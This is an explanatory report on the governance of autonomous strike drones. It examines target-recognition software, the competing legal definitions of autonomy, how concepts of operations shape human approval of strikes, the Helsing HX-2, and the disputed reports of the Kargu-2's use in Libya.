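# Governance of autonomous strike drones and their software: ethical review, concept of operations and human control

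## What is an autonomous strike drone, and what does its software decide?

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that armed forces use to attack. Some drop a bomb or fire a missile and fly home. Others are one-way drones, which carry a warhead and explode on the target. A one-way drone that can circle over an area while waiting or looking for a target is a loitering munition. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, an April 2023 submission to the UK Parliament, traces loitering munitions to the Israeli Harpy of the 1980s, which looked for enemy radars and attacked them. Later models are small enough for infantry to carry. The American Switchblade 300 weighs about 2.5 kilograms, fits in a backpack and has a range of roughly 10 kilometres.

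"Autonomous" is the harder word to define. In engineering it means only that a machine carries out a task without someone directing it at that moment. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November 2026, treat autonomy as a matter of degree and recommend examining a weapon's functions separately before labelling the whole machine. This is good advice for drones, because an aircraft can fly itself for an hour while its operator makes every decision about force.

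Arms manufacturers make most of the aircraft. AeroVironment in the United States builds the Switchblade, Israel Aerospace Industries builds the Harpy, and STM in Turkey builds the Kargu-2. The software may come from the same firm or from another. Auterion sells an operating system that other manufacturers install in their drones. Helsing, a German company, started in software and now also builds a strike drone, the HX-2. Palantir works on an earlier stage, the intelligence that leads to a launch.

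### One mission from report to impact

Military planners often divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A hypothetical drone mission shows where people and software take part in these steps. A brigade hears of an enemy tank at the edge of a wood, 15 kilometres behind the front, and wants to destroy it with one loitering munition.

A report of an enemy tank may come from a scout, or from software that has searched more footage than any staff could watch. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes models that recognise weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Software can also recommend targets. An officer still has to decide whether to believe the report, whether the tank is worth using a weapon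 on, and whether the attack would be lawful.

Before launch, the crew loads a route, a search area, a time limit and the kinds of object the drone may look for. These settings follow from the concept of operations, the plan for who does what, where and with whose approval. Software checks the aircraft and flies the take-off. The legal definitions are based on what people still do after "activation", which is either the launch or the later moment when the crew switches on an attack mode.

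On the way, an autopilot follows the route by satellite positioning or, where that fails, by comparing the ground below with stored images. A person can steer over a video link instead. There is little debate about this stage, but a navigation error of two kilometres could lead the drone to search the wrong village.

When the drone is over the wood, its software sweeps the camera across the area and marks objects that might be vehicles. If the link holds, the operator watches the same video and can point the camera elsewhere. Without a link, people influence the search only through the boundary someone drew before launch.

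Next, the software labels one of the objects "tank". The operator can check the label against the picture and against information the drone's cameras cannot capture, such as a radio message that a friendly unit came through that wood in the morning.

Approval can take two forms. With a human in the loop, the drone cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks on its own unless a supervising person stops it. If the operator does nothing, for example because of distraction or a lost connection, the drone still attacks in the second case but not in the first. According to Watts, AeroVironment advertises the Switchblade 300 as an in-the-loop weapon. Its operator can also call off a strike if, for example, a civilian walks into view.

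Official usage is looser than these definitions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, covers a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones where a human initiates actions, and looks ahead to systems where AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but how much that guarantees depends on which decisions count as critical.

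In the final approach the drone dives, and software can keep it aimed at its target until impact. The operator can break off the attack for as long as the link and the drone's design allow. Because the strike destroys the drone, a second drone or a satellite photographs the result. Software can compare these images with earlier ones, and an officer decides whether to send another strike drone.

### Recognition, terminal guidance and jamming

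Automatic target recognition is software that detects objects in sensor images and assigns them to classes. Developers typically train it on many hand-labelled pictures, from which it learns which visual patterns go with which label. In flight, it draws boxes around likely objects in each new frame, gives each box a class and a score, and reports the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold chosen by a person. A lower threshold catches more targets that are hard to see, such as a tank under a camouflage net, but also produces more false alarms. The scores become less reliable when the scene differs from the training pictures, for example because of fresh snow, a burnt-out hull or a metal cage welded onto the turret.

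How often the label is wrong depends heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. Over a battlefield with 50 tanks and 50 trucks, nearly every alarm is correct. Over a district with 5 tanks and 500 cars, tractors and lorries, the same software produces about five correct alarms and five false ones. A commander can therefore learn rather little from a single accuracy figure supplied by the manufacturer.

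The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, uses a broader term, "target profile", for the pattern that a weapon looks for. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes a target profile as a generalised approximation of a type of target. A profile need not be a picture, and matching it need not involve AI. The Harpy, for example, only has to match a radar signal.

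Terminal guidance has the narrower job of keeping the drone on an object that someone or something has already picked, for the last part of the flight. A simple version stores the patch of image around the object, looks for the best match in each new frame, and steers to keep that match in the centre. It doesn't need to classify the object, for example as a tank. When it fails, it tends to switch to a similar-looking object nearby or lose the original in smoke. Lundgren and Wood consider autonomous tracking of a target that a person has identified "much less fraught" than a system that finds the target itself and hands the tracking to a person. That seems right, provided the person identified the correct object and nothing important changes during the dive.

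Jamming is the main military argument for putting these functions on board. Remote control needs a radio link to carry video back and commands out, and a jammer drowns that link in noise. The link also tends to be worst near the target, where the drone is low, far from its operator's antenna and close to the enemy's transmitters. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons argues that the war in Ukraine showed AI-enabled weapons are necessary because electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, discusses terminal guidance after a lost link using the examples of the Switchblade 600 and the drones of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025.

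Jamming justifies less autonomy than it may first appear to. If the radio link fails in the last kilometre, after the operator has chosen a target, terminal guidance is enough. If the link fails before the drone reaches the target area, terminal guidance has no target to track, and the designers must have decided beforehand whether the drone aborts the attack or selects a target itself. Jamming makes the second option attractive to an army that doesn't want to waste drones, but not unavoidable. Some units in Ukraine have avoided the radio problem altogether by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable.

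### Why a recognised tank may not be a lawful target

Even when the software correctly identifies an object as a tank, international humanitarian law imposes three rules on the attacker, set out in Articles 48, 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so they may not target a combine harvester, even if it looks like an armoured vehicle from above. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which may rule out striking a broken-down tank beside a full apartment block. Precaution requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, for instance by breaking off the drone's dive when a bus stops next to the tank.

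Recognition settles only part of the first question. The software will still label a tank "tank" when its crew has climbed out and is surrendering, and the law protects people who surrender. To judge proportionality, the attacker must estimate who is in the apartment block and how much this tank matters to the enemy today, and the camera image shows neither. Software can help by counting the people in view or estimating the reach of the blast, but somebody must still weigh the harm to those people against the value of destroying the tank. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats "context-specific human assessments" as a requirement of the law.

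This does not settle when the person must make the assessment. A commander can judge much before launch if the area is empty and the flight takes three minutes, but the same judgement may be worthless if the flight takes forty minutes and the target is on a road that civilians use. Much of the disagreement over definitions is about this difference between what a person judged and what the drone encounters.

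### Two definitions and one drone

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version read "human operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the new text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks. The definition expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so a drone with a human on the loop counts as autonomous under the directive.

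The ICRC definition starts in nearly the same way: autonomous weapons select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Lundgren and Wood group both definitions under the "standard view", although the two differ in what else they include.

US policy also defines a second category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership*, written before the 2023 revision, accordingly excludes from autonomous weapons those loitering munitions that wait for the right moment to strike a target a person has designated. The ICRC (2026) focuses on what the user knows. After activation, sensors trigger the strike when something matches the target profile, so the user "cannot determine in advance who or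 what will be struck" and does not know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

A case from Tan's article shows the difference. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. One drone from the swarm might then search the area, find a tank and attack it without human approval.

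A Pentagon lawyer could call this drone semi-autonomous because a person selected the group, this tank presumably belonged to it, and the Pentagon gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. By the ICRC's wording, the drone is autonomous because its user knew only that it would hit some tank in the area, and a match between sensor data and a profile determined which. Tan, who does not defend the semi-autonomous label, thinks the scattering arguably breaks the chain of human judgement, and he criticises the Pentagon for not saying how tightly a target group must be bounded. The label matters because US policy reserves its extra layer of senior review for autonomous weapons.

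According to the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, many existing weapons meet several of the US definitions, depending on the mode in which they operate. Outsiders usually cannot see which mode is in use. Watts, who helped to catalogue loitering munitions from public material, concludes that researchers generally cannot tell whether a given system is an autonomous weapon, because they cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike.

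Lundgren and Wood instead object that the standard view covers too much. It includes landmines, missile interceptors and, read literally, combat dogs. Stricter definitions cover too little. The UK once reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The definition that government experts agreed in the Geneva treaty talks in 2026 adds that the system must be able to engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

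They propose a base definition with optional parts. The base is a machine-based weapon that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. A drafter then adds whatever the purpose requires, such as the level of autonomy, the functions that have it, whether the weapon is for use against people or objects, and whether it flies in a swarm. In these terms, the drone that an operator pointed at the tank by the wood is an anti-materiel weapon with autonomy in tracking and engagement. The drone among the scattered tanks also has autonomy in finding and selecting targets. This describes the drones more clearly than either official label does, and using it doesn't commit anyone to a view on what should be legal, a question the two authors deliberately leave aside.

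Lundgren and Wood list ten kinds of optional part, but none covers the size of the search area, the length of the flight or the age of the report that prompted it. They say the list is open, so a drafter could add these details, which are most of what matters in Tan's example. If the report had been two minutes old and the search area the size of a football pitch, the commander would have known almost exactly which tanks the drones would find.

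## How does the concept of operations fix what the human decides?

The concept of operations is the plan for using a system. It covers the system's tasks, targets, area, duration and communications, and who approves what and when. Officers use it to set limits that are not built into the drone, such as those on the age of a target report and the size of a search area. Operators in two brigades with the same drone can face quite different decisions if one brigade plans to send it after a particular tank and the other to look for tanks.

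Seven choices in a concept of operations most affect the degree of human control: the class of target, the area, the duration, the number of drones, the data link, the form of approval, and what the drone does when the link fails. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, includes most of them among its control measures. These measures partly compensate for what the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know in advance. Users can restrict the weapon, keep civilians out of the area with barriers and warnings, or supervise the weapon while it operates.

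At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts applied these measures to fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination suited them all. Boulanin and colleagues therefore propose a general test, which requires users to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it is used and to exercise judgement over the specific attack. The test is sensible, but armies could easily disagree about how much certainty is reasonable.

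### Target class, area and duration

Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari (2026) expects better sensors and machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places. A planner can resist or encourage this expansion when choosing the target class. "Tanks" is a fairly safe class because civilians don't drive them, whereas "vehicles" includes civilian vans as well as the enemy's fuel lorries, which a commander may badly want to hit.

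People are the hardest class of target, since a soldier who surrenders or collapses gains legal protection within seconds but may look much the same to a camera as before. For weapons that attack people, Boulanin and colleagues think that supervision, or even direct human control of each attack, is likely to be necessary in all circumstances. For weapons that attack objects, they accept that an army might do without a supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if its other limits on the weapon protect civilians well enough.

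Area and duration determine how many wrong objects the drone gets a chance to attack. An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how quickly the chances add up. Suppose that a district has three civilian vehicles per square kilometre and that the software mistakes 2 per cent of them for tanks. The expected number of false matches in one complete search is

civilian vehicles per km² × area in km² × false-match rate.

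A search of 4 km² gives 3 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.24 expected false matches. A search of 25 km² gives 3 × 25 × 0.02 = 1.5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 22 per cent in the small area and 78 per cent in the large one. The software and the operator's training are identical in both cases, so the chance rises only because someone chose a larger search area.

Searching for longer can add as many false matches as searching a larger area. Suppose that a road through the 4 km² box carries two civilian vehicles a minute and that the drone circles for half an hour. Another 60 vehicles pass under the camera, which adds 1.2 expected false matches and brings the total to 1.44, nearly as many as in one sweep of the large box. Not every false match leads to a strike, because an operator may reject it and a one-way drone can hit only one thing. The 2 per cent false-match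 rate would also vary in practice. If the software mistakes a model of tractor for a target once, it will probably do so again, so the rate could be far higher in one farming district than in the next.

### The link and the rule for losing it

The concept of operations also has to specify what data the link carries. With live video, the operator can see a bus pull up beside a tank, which a single still image would not show. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and that the user's direct control shrinks as the delay grows.

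Planners then choose a form of approval. The same study describes four types of deliberation, which Boulanin and colleagues adapted from work by Daniele Amoroso and others. In the most demanding type, users deliberate about the target before every use of force. In the second, the weapon offers a list of targets from which users choose. In the third, it selects one target and waits for approval. In the least demanding, it selects and attacks while users keep a veto. The study warns that in the second and third types, the weapon is in effect autonomous if users merely rubber-stamp what the machine has calculated.

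Human control depends on the rule for a lost link, because an enemy can use jamming to prevent a person from approving or vetoing a strike. The rule might have the drone break off, return to a set place, destroy itself, wait for the link to come back, or carry on. Boulanin and colleagues advise planners to expect jamming and to rely more heavily on limits that work without a link, such as a narrow target class and a fail-safe. A plan that promises human approval is therefore incomplete without a rule for a lost link, because that rule determines whether the drone can strike without approval.

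### Decisions before the operator sees a screen

In a NATO campaign, people begin choosing targets long before anyone launches a weapon. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) reconstructs the process from doctrine, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. Military staff study how the enemy's systems fit together, review the intelligence on each proposed target, and check whether attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A board then discusses the target, and the commander approves it, rejects it or asks for more intelligence. Other staff match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The attacking unit then receives the target and all the constraints set so far, and plans its mission in detail.

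Ekelhof's clearest example, in a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, is an F-16 strike that involves no autonomous weapon. The pilot flies through cloud and heavy rain at night to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. The staff have already validated the compound and judged the risk to civilians to be low. The aircraft's computer suggests the moment of release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the target and makes no legal assessment of it during the flight. Ekelhof would ask how the military organisation controls the critical targeting decisions, which many people share. She suggests that whether this pilot controls the weapon may be the wrong question.

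If she is right, a click by the drone operator in the last minute is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Roorda (2015) similarly concludes in *NATO's Targeting Process* that in many situations armed forces may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that they follow steps like NATO's and that people still decide when and how to use the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues also want safeguards throughout the chain of command, but they reject the idea that earlier involvement can replace control at the point of use. They worry that when many people share a decision, each feels less responsible for it.

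The F-16 case supports Ekelhof's argument for some drones but not for others. The staff in her case chose a compound, which cannot move, and the bombs flew to that place. A staff that approves "tanks in this wood" has approved a description, which must later be matched to an object. The earlier decisions still apply to the strike as long as the weapon hits recognisably the same thing that people examined. That is usually true of a fixed radar station, but it was no longer true of the tanks that scattered before Tan's swarm arrived. Ekelhof allows for this to some extent, noting that the pilot's role in ensuring lawfulness may be very different when targets appear at short notice.

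### The HX-2 from target report to impact

Helsing's HX-2 strike drone is a useful case because the company has described the drone's attack sequence to journalists. Helsing's product page, *HX-2*, gives a weight of 12 kilograms, a range of up to 100 kilometres and a top speed of 220 km/h. The drone has four electric propellers and carries a warhead of up to 4 kilograms, which can be designed for use against armour or buildings. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, an English version of a July 2025 report by the German site hartpunkt, lists three software functions: navigation without satellites, automatic target recognition, and terminal guidance that keeps working if the data link drops.

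Niklas Köhler, a co-founder of Helsing, explained to selected journalists how these functions fit together in an attack. According to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, the sequence has five steps:

1. Any reconnaissance source sends a target report with coordinates and a description, for example a main battle tank in position.
2. The operator gives the launch order.
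3. The drone flies to the area and looks for the reported target by itself.
4. The operator confirms that the object it has found is the one to attack.
5. The drone carries out the attack automatically.

People make decisions at three of these steps. Whoever writes the report decides that there is a tank at those coordinates. The operator or a superior decides at launch that the tank is worth using a drone on. Whoever plans the mission decides how far from the coordinates the drone may search. That distance can't be small on a long mission. Even at top speed, a flight of 100 kilometres takes 27 minutes, and by then a tank driving at 20 km/h could be nine kilometres from where the scout saw it. The published sequence includes no limit on the search area and no maximum age for the report.

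The confirmation comes last and draws on the best information, but as UAS Vision describes it, the operator confirms only that this is the reported target. The law requires more than that. An operator could correctly confirm that this is the reported tank and overlook the ambulance behind it. A careful army would train its operators to treat the confirmation as a new decision about whether to attack, and would make sure that the picture shows enough of the surroundings for them to make it. Helsing's description is compatible with that practice but doesn't require it.

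After confirmation, the operator has little time to reverse the decision. At 220 km/h the drone covers about 60 metres a second, so it flies about 180 metres in the last three seconds, which Köhler calls decisive for hitting the target. A command to break off takes effect only after the operator's reaction time and the link's delay.

UAS Vision reports Köhler's idea that future software might one day let a drone pull away when a tank crew hides behind smoke, then attack again once the smoke has cleared. The operator would have confirmed the target before the smoke, and by the second approach the crew may have climbed out or a different vehicle may be standing there. Planners should decide in advance whether the first confirmation still holds. They could make it expire as soon as the camera loses sight of the target, which would require a new confirmation and therefore a working link.

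### "In or on the loop" when there is no link

Published descriptions of the HX-2 use three different labels for the human role. UAS Vision calls it a weapon with an operator "on the loop", but describes the drone waiting for confirmation, which puts the operator in the loop. Calibre Defence uses "human-in-the-loop", as do Helsing's representatives, according to *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026). On its own page, Helsing promises that a human stays "in or on the loop for all critical decisions".

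Because of the word "or", a drone can satisfy the promise either by attacking only when a person approves or by attacking unless a person objects. The term "critical decisions", like the Pentagon's "critical operational decisions", also leaves open which decisions count. If the launch is the critical decision, a person could be in the loop for it and absent for the next half hour.

The same page states that the drone can "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal". In Köhler's sequence, a human gives confirmation between searching and engaging. The operator needs a link to do this, because confirming requires receiving a picture and sending back an answer. Helsing could reconcile the two statements in several ways.

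The drone may not attack until an operator confirms the target. "Engage without a signal" would then refer only to the final approach, after that confirmation. This reading fits Calibre Defence's account of tracking over a disrupted link, but fits less well with Helsing's claim that the drone is "immune" to electronic warfare, since an enemy who jams the whole search area could prevent every attack.

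The drone might also have contact only some of the time. Helsing's full phrase is "without a signal or a continuous data connection", so the drone could search while out of contact, climb until the link returns, send its picture and wait for an answer. A human would still make the decision, but this would use battery and time, and the tank may move before the answer arrives.

The launch order may instead count as the approval. The word "re-identify" suggests that a person has already identified this tank in reconnaissance footage and the drone only has to find it again. A person would then really have chosen the target, before the drone detected anything. How far that choice controls which tank is struck depends on what the software compares. If it looks for the class "main battle tank" rather than for distinguishing marks of one vehicle, it may find another tank and treat it as the same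 one.

Finally, a user could let the drone make the engagement decision. According to Calibre Defence, Helsing could technically give its software this decision but declines to do so for ethical reasons, in line with its own commitment and with what Western armed forces ask for. Policy, rather than a missing capability, therefore seems to keep a person in the sequence.

On the public evidence, an attack that waits for confirmation is the most likely design, because two separate press accounts say that a human makes the engagement decision. Both rely on Helsing's own statements, however, and the product page is compatible with all four possibilities. In these descriptions Helsing does not give a false-match rate or explain what the drone does when it has a match but no link, who can change that setting, or how long a confirmation stays valid. Köhler speaks of 3,000 to 4,000 test flights to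 calibrate a system, but their purpose is to make it fly accurately to the target, which is a different skill from picking the right one. Barone reports that Helsing's simulator for HX-2 operators has several autonomy modes, from highly assisted to more manual, but does not say whether any of them omits the confirmation. Because Helsing can update the software over the air, answers that are correct at purchase may need checking again later.

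### Four ways to use the same drone

Suppose a brigade has a drone with the HX-2's published functions and wants to destroy the tank at the edge of the wood. The brigade can give the operator four different roles by changing only the plan. Press accounts of the HX-2 support the first two arrangements in the table. The other two are hypothetical uses of the same functions.

| Arrangement | Last decision a person makes | If the operator does nothing | If the link fails |
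|---|---|---|---|
| Operator confirms | Approves an attack on the object in the picture | No attack | The drone breaks off |
| Target chosen before the link is lost | Chooses the object while the link still works | No attack | No attack before the choice; after it, the drone completes the attack |
| Attack unless stopped | Stops the attack or lets it continue | Attack | Attack, unless the plan orders the drone to break off |
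| Release into an area | Launches the drone with a set area, time limit and target class | Attack on an object that matches | No difference |

"Operator confirms" gives the person deciding the most information, but it also leaves the attack most vulnerable to jamming. If the brigade is losing too many attacks in the last kilometre, it can let the drone carry on once someone has confirmed the target, which changes the arrangement to "target chosen before the link is lost". The operator has still judged this particular tank, but the brigade gives up the chance to call off the dive if a civilian appears. That loss is small if the dive lasts ten seconds and serious if the drone first has to fly another five minutes.

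Under "attack unless stopped", a person may have very little time to veto an attack. A drone that starts its dive a kilometre away at 220 km/h arrives in about 16 seconds. If the link fails and the plan doesn't order the drone to break off, nobody can stop it, and the brigade is using "release into an area" without having chosen to. Boulanin and colleagues treat a weapon as remotely controlled if a person must decide on each target, and as autonomous if a person merely supervises it. Jamming can't turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one if the plan requires the drone to break off when the link fails.

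"Release into an area" relies entirely on what people decided before launch, which may be enough in some places. If there are no civilian vehicles in the area, even poor software can't mistake one for a target, although the drone could still attack friendly troops or a crew that has surrendered. Near a busy road, the earlier calculation of false matches applies, and nobody is there to reject them.

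### More drones for each operator

UAS Vision notes that most drones in Ukraine still need a pilot, so a unit can't fly more of them at once than it has pilots. Automatic flight removes that limit. Helsing sells the HX-2 together with Altra, its software for connecting reconnaissance with strikes. Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform* describes how Altra combines reports from drones, spotters and other sources into one picture and suggests which weapon to use on which target. Operators can then direct swarms of strike drones that arrive at a set time or in numbers too large for the enemy to stop.

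Helsing's launch announcement (2024) describes swarms of HX-2s "controlled by single human operators". In an interview for Rozouvan's *DSEI 2025* (2025), Gundbert Scherf, another co-founder, summed up the aim as "less operators and more drones". Competitors are moving the same way. Airbus' *The brain behind the mission* (2026) presents human supervision as an advance on the "restrictive" pairing of one operator with one drone. Neither Helsing's announcement nor its Altra page gives a number of drones per operator.

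The number matters because software can take over the flying and leave the approvals where they were. Here is another illustrative calculation. Twenty drones are searching, and each reports a possible target every two minutes. One operator has to approve or reject every report. The time available for each decision is

reporting interval × number of operators ÷ number of drones,

or 120 × 1 ÷ 20 = 6 seconds. Within six seconds the operator has to look at the picture, compare it with the original report, check for civilians and friendly troops, and answer. Nor will the reports arrive neatly spaced. If they come at random, about four in ten follow the previous one within three seconds.

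An operator who needs 15 seconds for each decision can handle eight reports in two minutes, but twenty arrive in that time, so 60 are waiting after ten minutes. The plan must specify what the drones do meanwhile. They can circle, which drains their batteries and exposes them to enemy fire, or the brigade can let them attack unless someone stops them. An army that began with "operator confirms" could drift into weaker human control because of the operators' workload, without anyone deciding that machines should choose targets.

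Software can relieve some of this pressure. If four drones report the same tank and a program such as Altra merges the reports, the operator has 24 seconds instead of six. Raising the threshold for reporting also reduces the load, but the drones then miss more real targets. Approving targets in groups helps less than it seems to, because an operator who takes a minute to approve ten attacks with one click still has only six seconds for each vehicle.

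An older rule of thumb suggests a very different staffing level. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work on robots Boulanin and colleagues cite, calculate the people needed by adding the number of vehicles, the number of payloads and one safety officer. That makes three people for one drone with one payload, and 41 for twenty such drones. The formula doesn't account for how much the software does, so it probably overstates the crew needed for drones that fly themselves. But it reflects their finding that one person cannot effectively watch the targets, the surroundings and the machine at the same time, and automatic flight relieves the operator of only part of that work.

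Maxwell Adams, a director of product management at Helsing, told Rozouvan that missions could go ten times faster with Altra linked to SitaWare, the command software of the Danish firm Systematic. He was comparing this with a single operator who flies one drone and reviews the images after the mission. That gain is plausible in reconnaissance, but it doesn't indicate how long someone looks at a target before approving a strike. Barone finds Helsing's related description of Altra as a "10x force multiplier" hard to verify from open sources.

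The link with SitaWare also extends the software's influence to earlier decisions. According to Systematic (2025), data from the drones can help users produce target lists, plans and orders and task strike weapons faster. The two companies already work together on Project ASGARD, a British effort to speed up army targeting, according to Breaking Defense's *Helsing, Systematic partner on AI enabled swarm capabilities for European recon strikes* (2025). Ekelhof argued years before this partnership that technology that determines what data people see can influence the choice of targets at least as much as the weapon does. An operator who gets six seconds for each candidate depends heavily on the software that put it on the screen, and the operator's superior may be working from a list that the same software helped produce.

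A commander can limit the operator's workload by having only two of the twenty drones search at any time while the others wait on their launchers. The operator then has a full minute for each decision, but the swarm can no longer carry out saturation attacks, which are a large part of a swarm's appeal to buyers.

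## What has use in war shown about the human decision?

A concept of operations sets out who is supposed to approve a strike. To find out who approved one in an actual war, outsiders have to rely on official investigators, journalists, manufacturers and the warring armies. The source of a claim matters because manufacturers have drones to sell and armies want to seem both effective and law-abiding. Most of the public evidence is about what a drone can do rather than what one did on a particular day.

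### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. In 2020 forces loyal to Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove commander Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo on the country, wrote that large armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

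This official finding establishes less than it seems to. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit whom. "Programmed to attack" without a connection describes how someone set up the drones, and the Panel did not describe any particular attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target. Its two paragraphs on the weapon give no date, place or death toll for a Kargu-2 strike. The Panel did find that Turkey broke the embargo by supplying the drone. It listed the Kargu-2 among the violations simply as a "loitering munition", so the more alarming label in the text isn't independent evidence of how anyone used it.

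For this part of its report, the Panel drew on confidential military sources, the UN mission in Libya, published analyses, its own work and social media commentary. The French site Theatrum Belli points out that the investigators worked mostly at a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic. It argues that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic, the investigators could hardly know that the drones were flying entirely on their own.

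The claim soon grew stronger in press reports. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) stated as fact in its first sentence that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added "if confirmed" in the next. Connecticut Public (2021), a US broadcaster, announced the weapon's "wartime debut" in a March 2020 skirmish, but told its audience that the Panel had not explicitly said anyone was killed. The Panel had given 27 March as the start of the offensive, not as the date of a drone strike. Editorji (2022) reported that the drone had attacked one soldier "without any command from its operator".

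Even sceptical coverage went beyond what the Panel reported. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, reprints an article from The Verge that correctly noted how little the Panel had established. But the article also reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drone attacks. The Panel used those words about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, which are vehicles carrying missiles and radar.

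Turkish officials denied the story, but their denials don't settle it either. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order. But the Panel had attributed the offensive to Libyan forces, whose procedures may have been different. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, stressed that an operator presses a button, according to EurAsian Times. In 2026, however, STM quoted him celebrating the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargu drones in a live-fire exercise. That exercise proves nothing about Libya in 2020, but it makes it harder to accept that the product always needs someone to press a button.

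Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher among the first to write about the Panel's paragraph, took a more careful position, which still seems right, in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021). He said that the drone could attack people autonomously, that no outsider knew whether it had, and that checking would be difficult.

The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu thinks the search for the first killing by a robot focuses on the wrong question. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argues that a commander may lawfully release such a drone without live supervision if the area contains no civilians and the drone can spare people who are out of the fight. The second condition is difficult to meet when the targets are retreating soldiers, because software may detect a dropped rifle but miss an internal injury. The Panel did not say whether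 anyone used the Kargu-2 unlawfully, so Nasu's analysis shows what an investigator would need to ask but does not settle whether its use in Libya was lawful.

### Terminal guidance and small swarms in Ukraine

Armies have used far more strike drones in Ukraine, and the best-documented form of autonomy there is terminal guidance on a target that a person has chosen or confirmed. The German broadcaster DW visited an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk in spring 2026. Its report, republished by ABP Live as *German-Made AI Drones Deployed On Ukraine Front Line, Troops Flag Technical Issues*, describes the drone flying on autonomously once the pilot has confirmed a target the software has selected. The commander, call sign Black, said that crews normally fly towards a target found by reconnaissance pilots, but that the HX-2 can also identify targets independently.

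This matches Helsing's account of the HX-2's attack sequence, and it comes from a journalist who spoke to the drone's users. But the journalist did not see a confirmation. Cloud and navigation trouble led the crew to abort the mission that DW attended. On its next mission, with no journalist present, the crew hit a truck, and it later showed DW a video taken by a reconnaissance drone. Such a video can show the explosion, but not what was on the pilot's screen beforehand or how long the pilot looked at it.

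The military benefit of terminal guidance seems to be large. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful engagements from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The comparison isn't a controlled trial, and crews may save the better drones for clearer targets or better weather. A sergeant in the unit that DW visited gave a lower figure for the HF-1, Helsing's earlier and simpler drone, saying it had hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk after poor early results.

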